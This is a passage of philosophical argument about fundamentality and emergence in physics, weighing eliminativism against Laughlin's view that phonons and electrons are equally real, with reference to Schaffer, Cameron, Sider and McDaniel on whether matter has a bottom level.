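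A critic can answer that a bottom level may exist even if nobody knows what it is. Eliminativism would then be a claim about whatever is at that level, and it would still be coherent, though it would lose its convenient examples. This answer is sound, but it concedes to Laughlin that phonons and electrons have equal status, since neither would be at the bottom level.

The argument also assumes that there is a bottom level. Schaffer argued in 2003 that science provides no good evidence of one. Physicists have repeatedly found structure inside things they had thought were simple, and the Planck length is about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than anything they have probed. By 2010 Schaffer had come to think that there must be a foundation, because otherwise each thing would derive its existence from another without end. Ross Cameron had examined this intuition in 2008 and found little to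 support it except that a foundation would allow a more unified explanation of everything. If matter has no bottom level, eliminativism faces a serious problem, as Sider pointed out in 1993. Without simple particles, it implies that there are no material things at all.

Laughlin's view has a problem here too. Laughlin and Pines picture a hierarchy of theories, "each emerging from its parent". Either the hierarchy goes down forever or it has a first theory that did not emerge from another. If there is a first theory, at least one law does not have a collective origin, and Laughlin's claim that all physical laws have one is false.

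The critic's argument doesn't require a most fundamental level, because one thing can be more fundamental than another even if no such level exists. A daughter is younger than her mother whether or not there was a first human being. Phonons depend on electrons and nuclei, and would still do so if electrons turned out to depend on string-nets. When a crystal melts, its phonons cease to be well defined, but its electrons remain. So the argument from the vacuum can show only that electrons also depend on something else, not that phonons are as fundamental as electrons.

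Some philosophers would use this to bring back the ranking of reality. Kris McDaniel has argued that existence comes in degrees, and someone who agrees could say that electrons are less real than string-nets and phonons less real still. But it is hard to say what being less real consists in. Phonons carry energy, scatter neutrons and help make mercury superconduct, and they would do all this just as much however many levels lay below them. If "less real" means only that a phonon depends on more things than an electron does, Laughlin can accept that phonons are less real.
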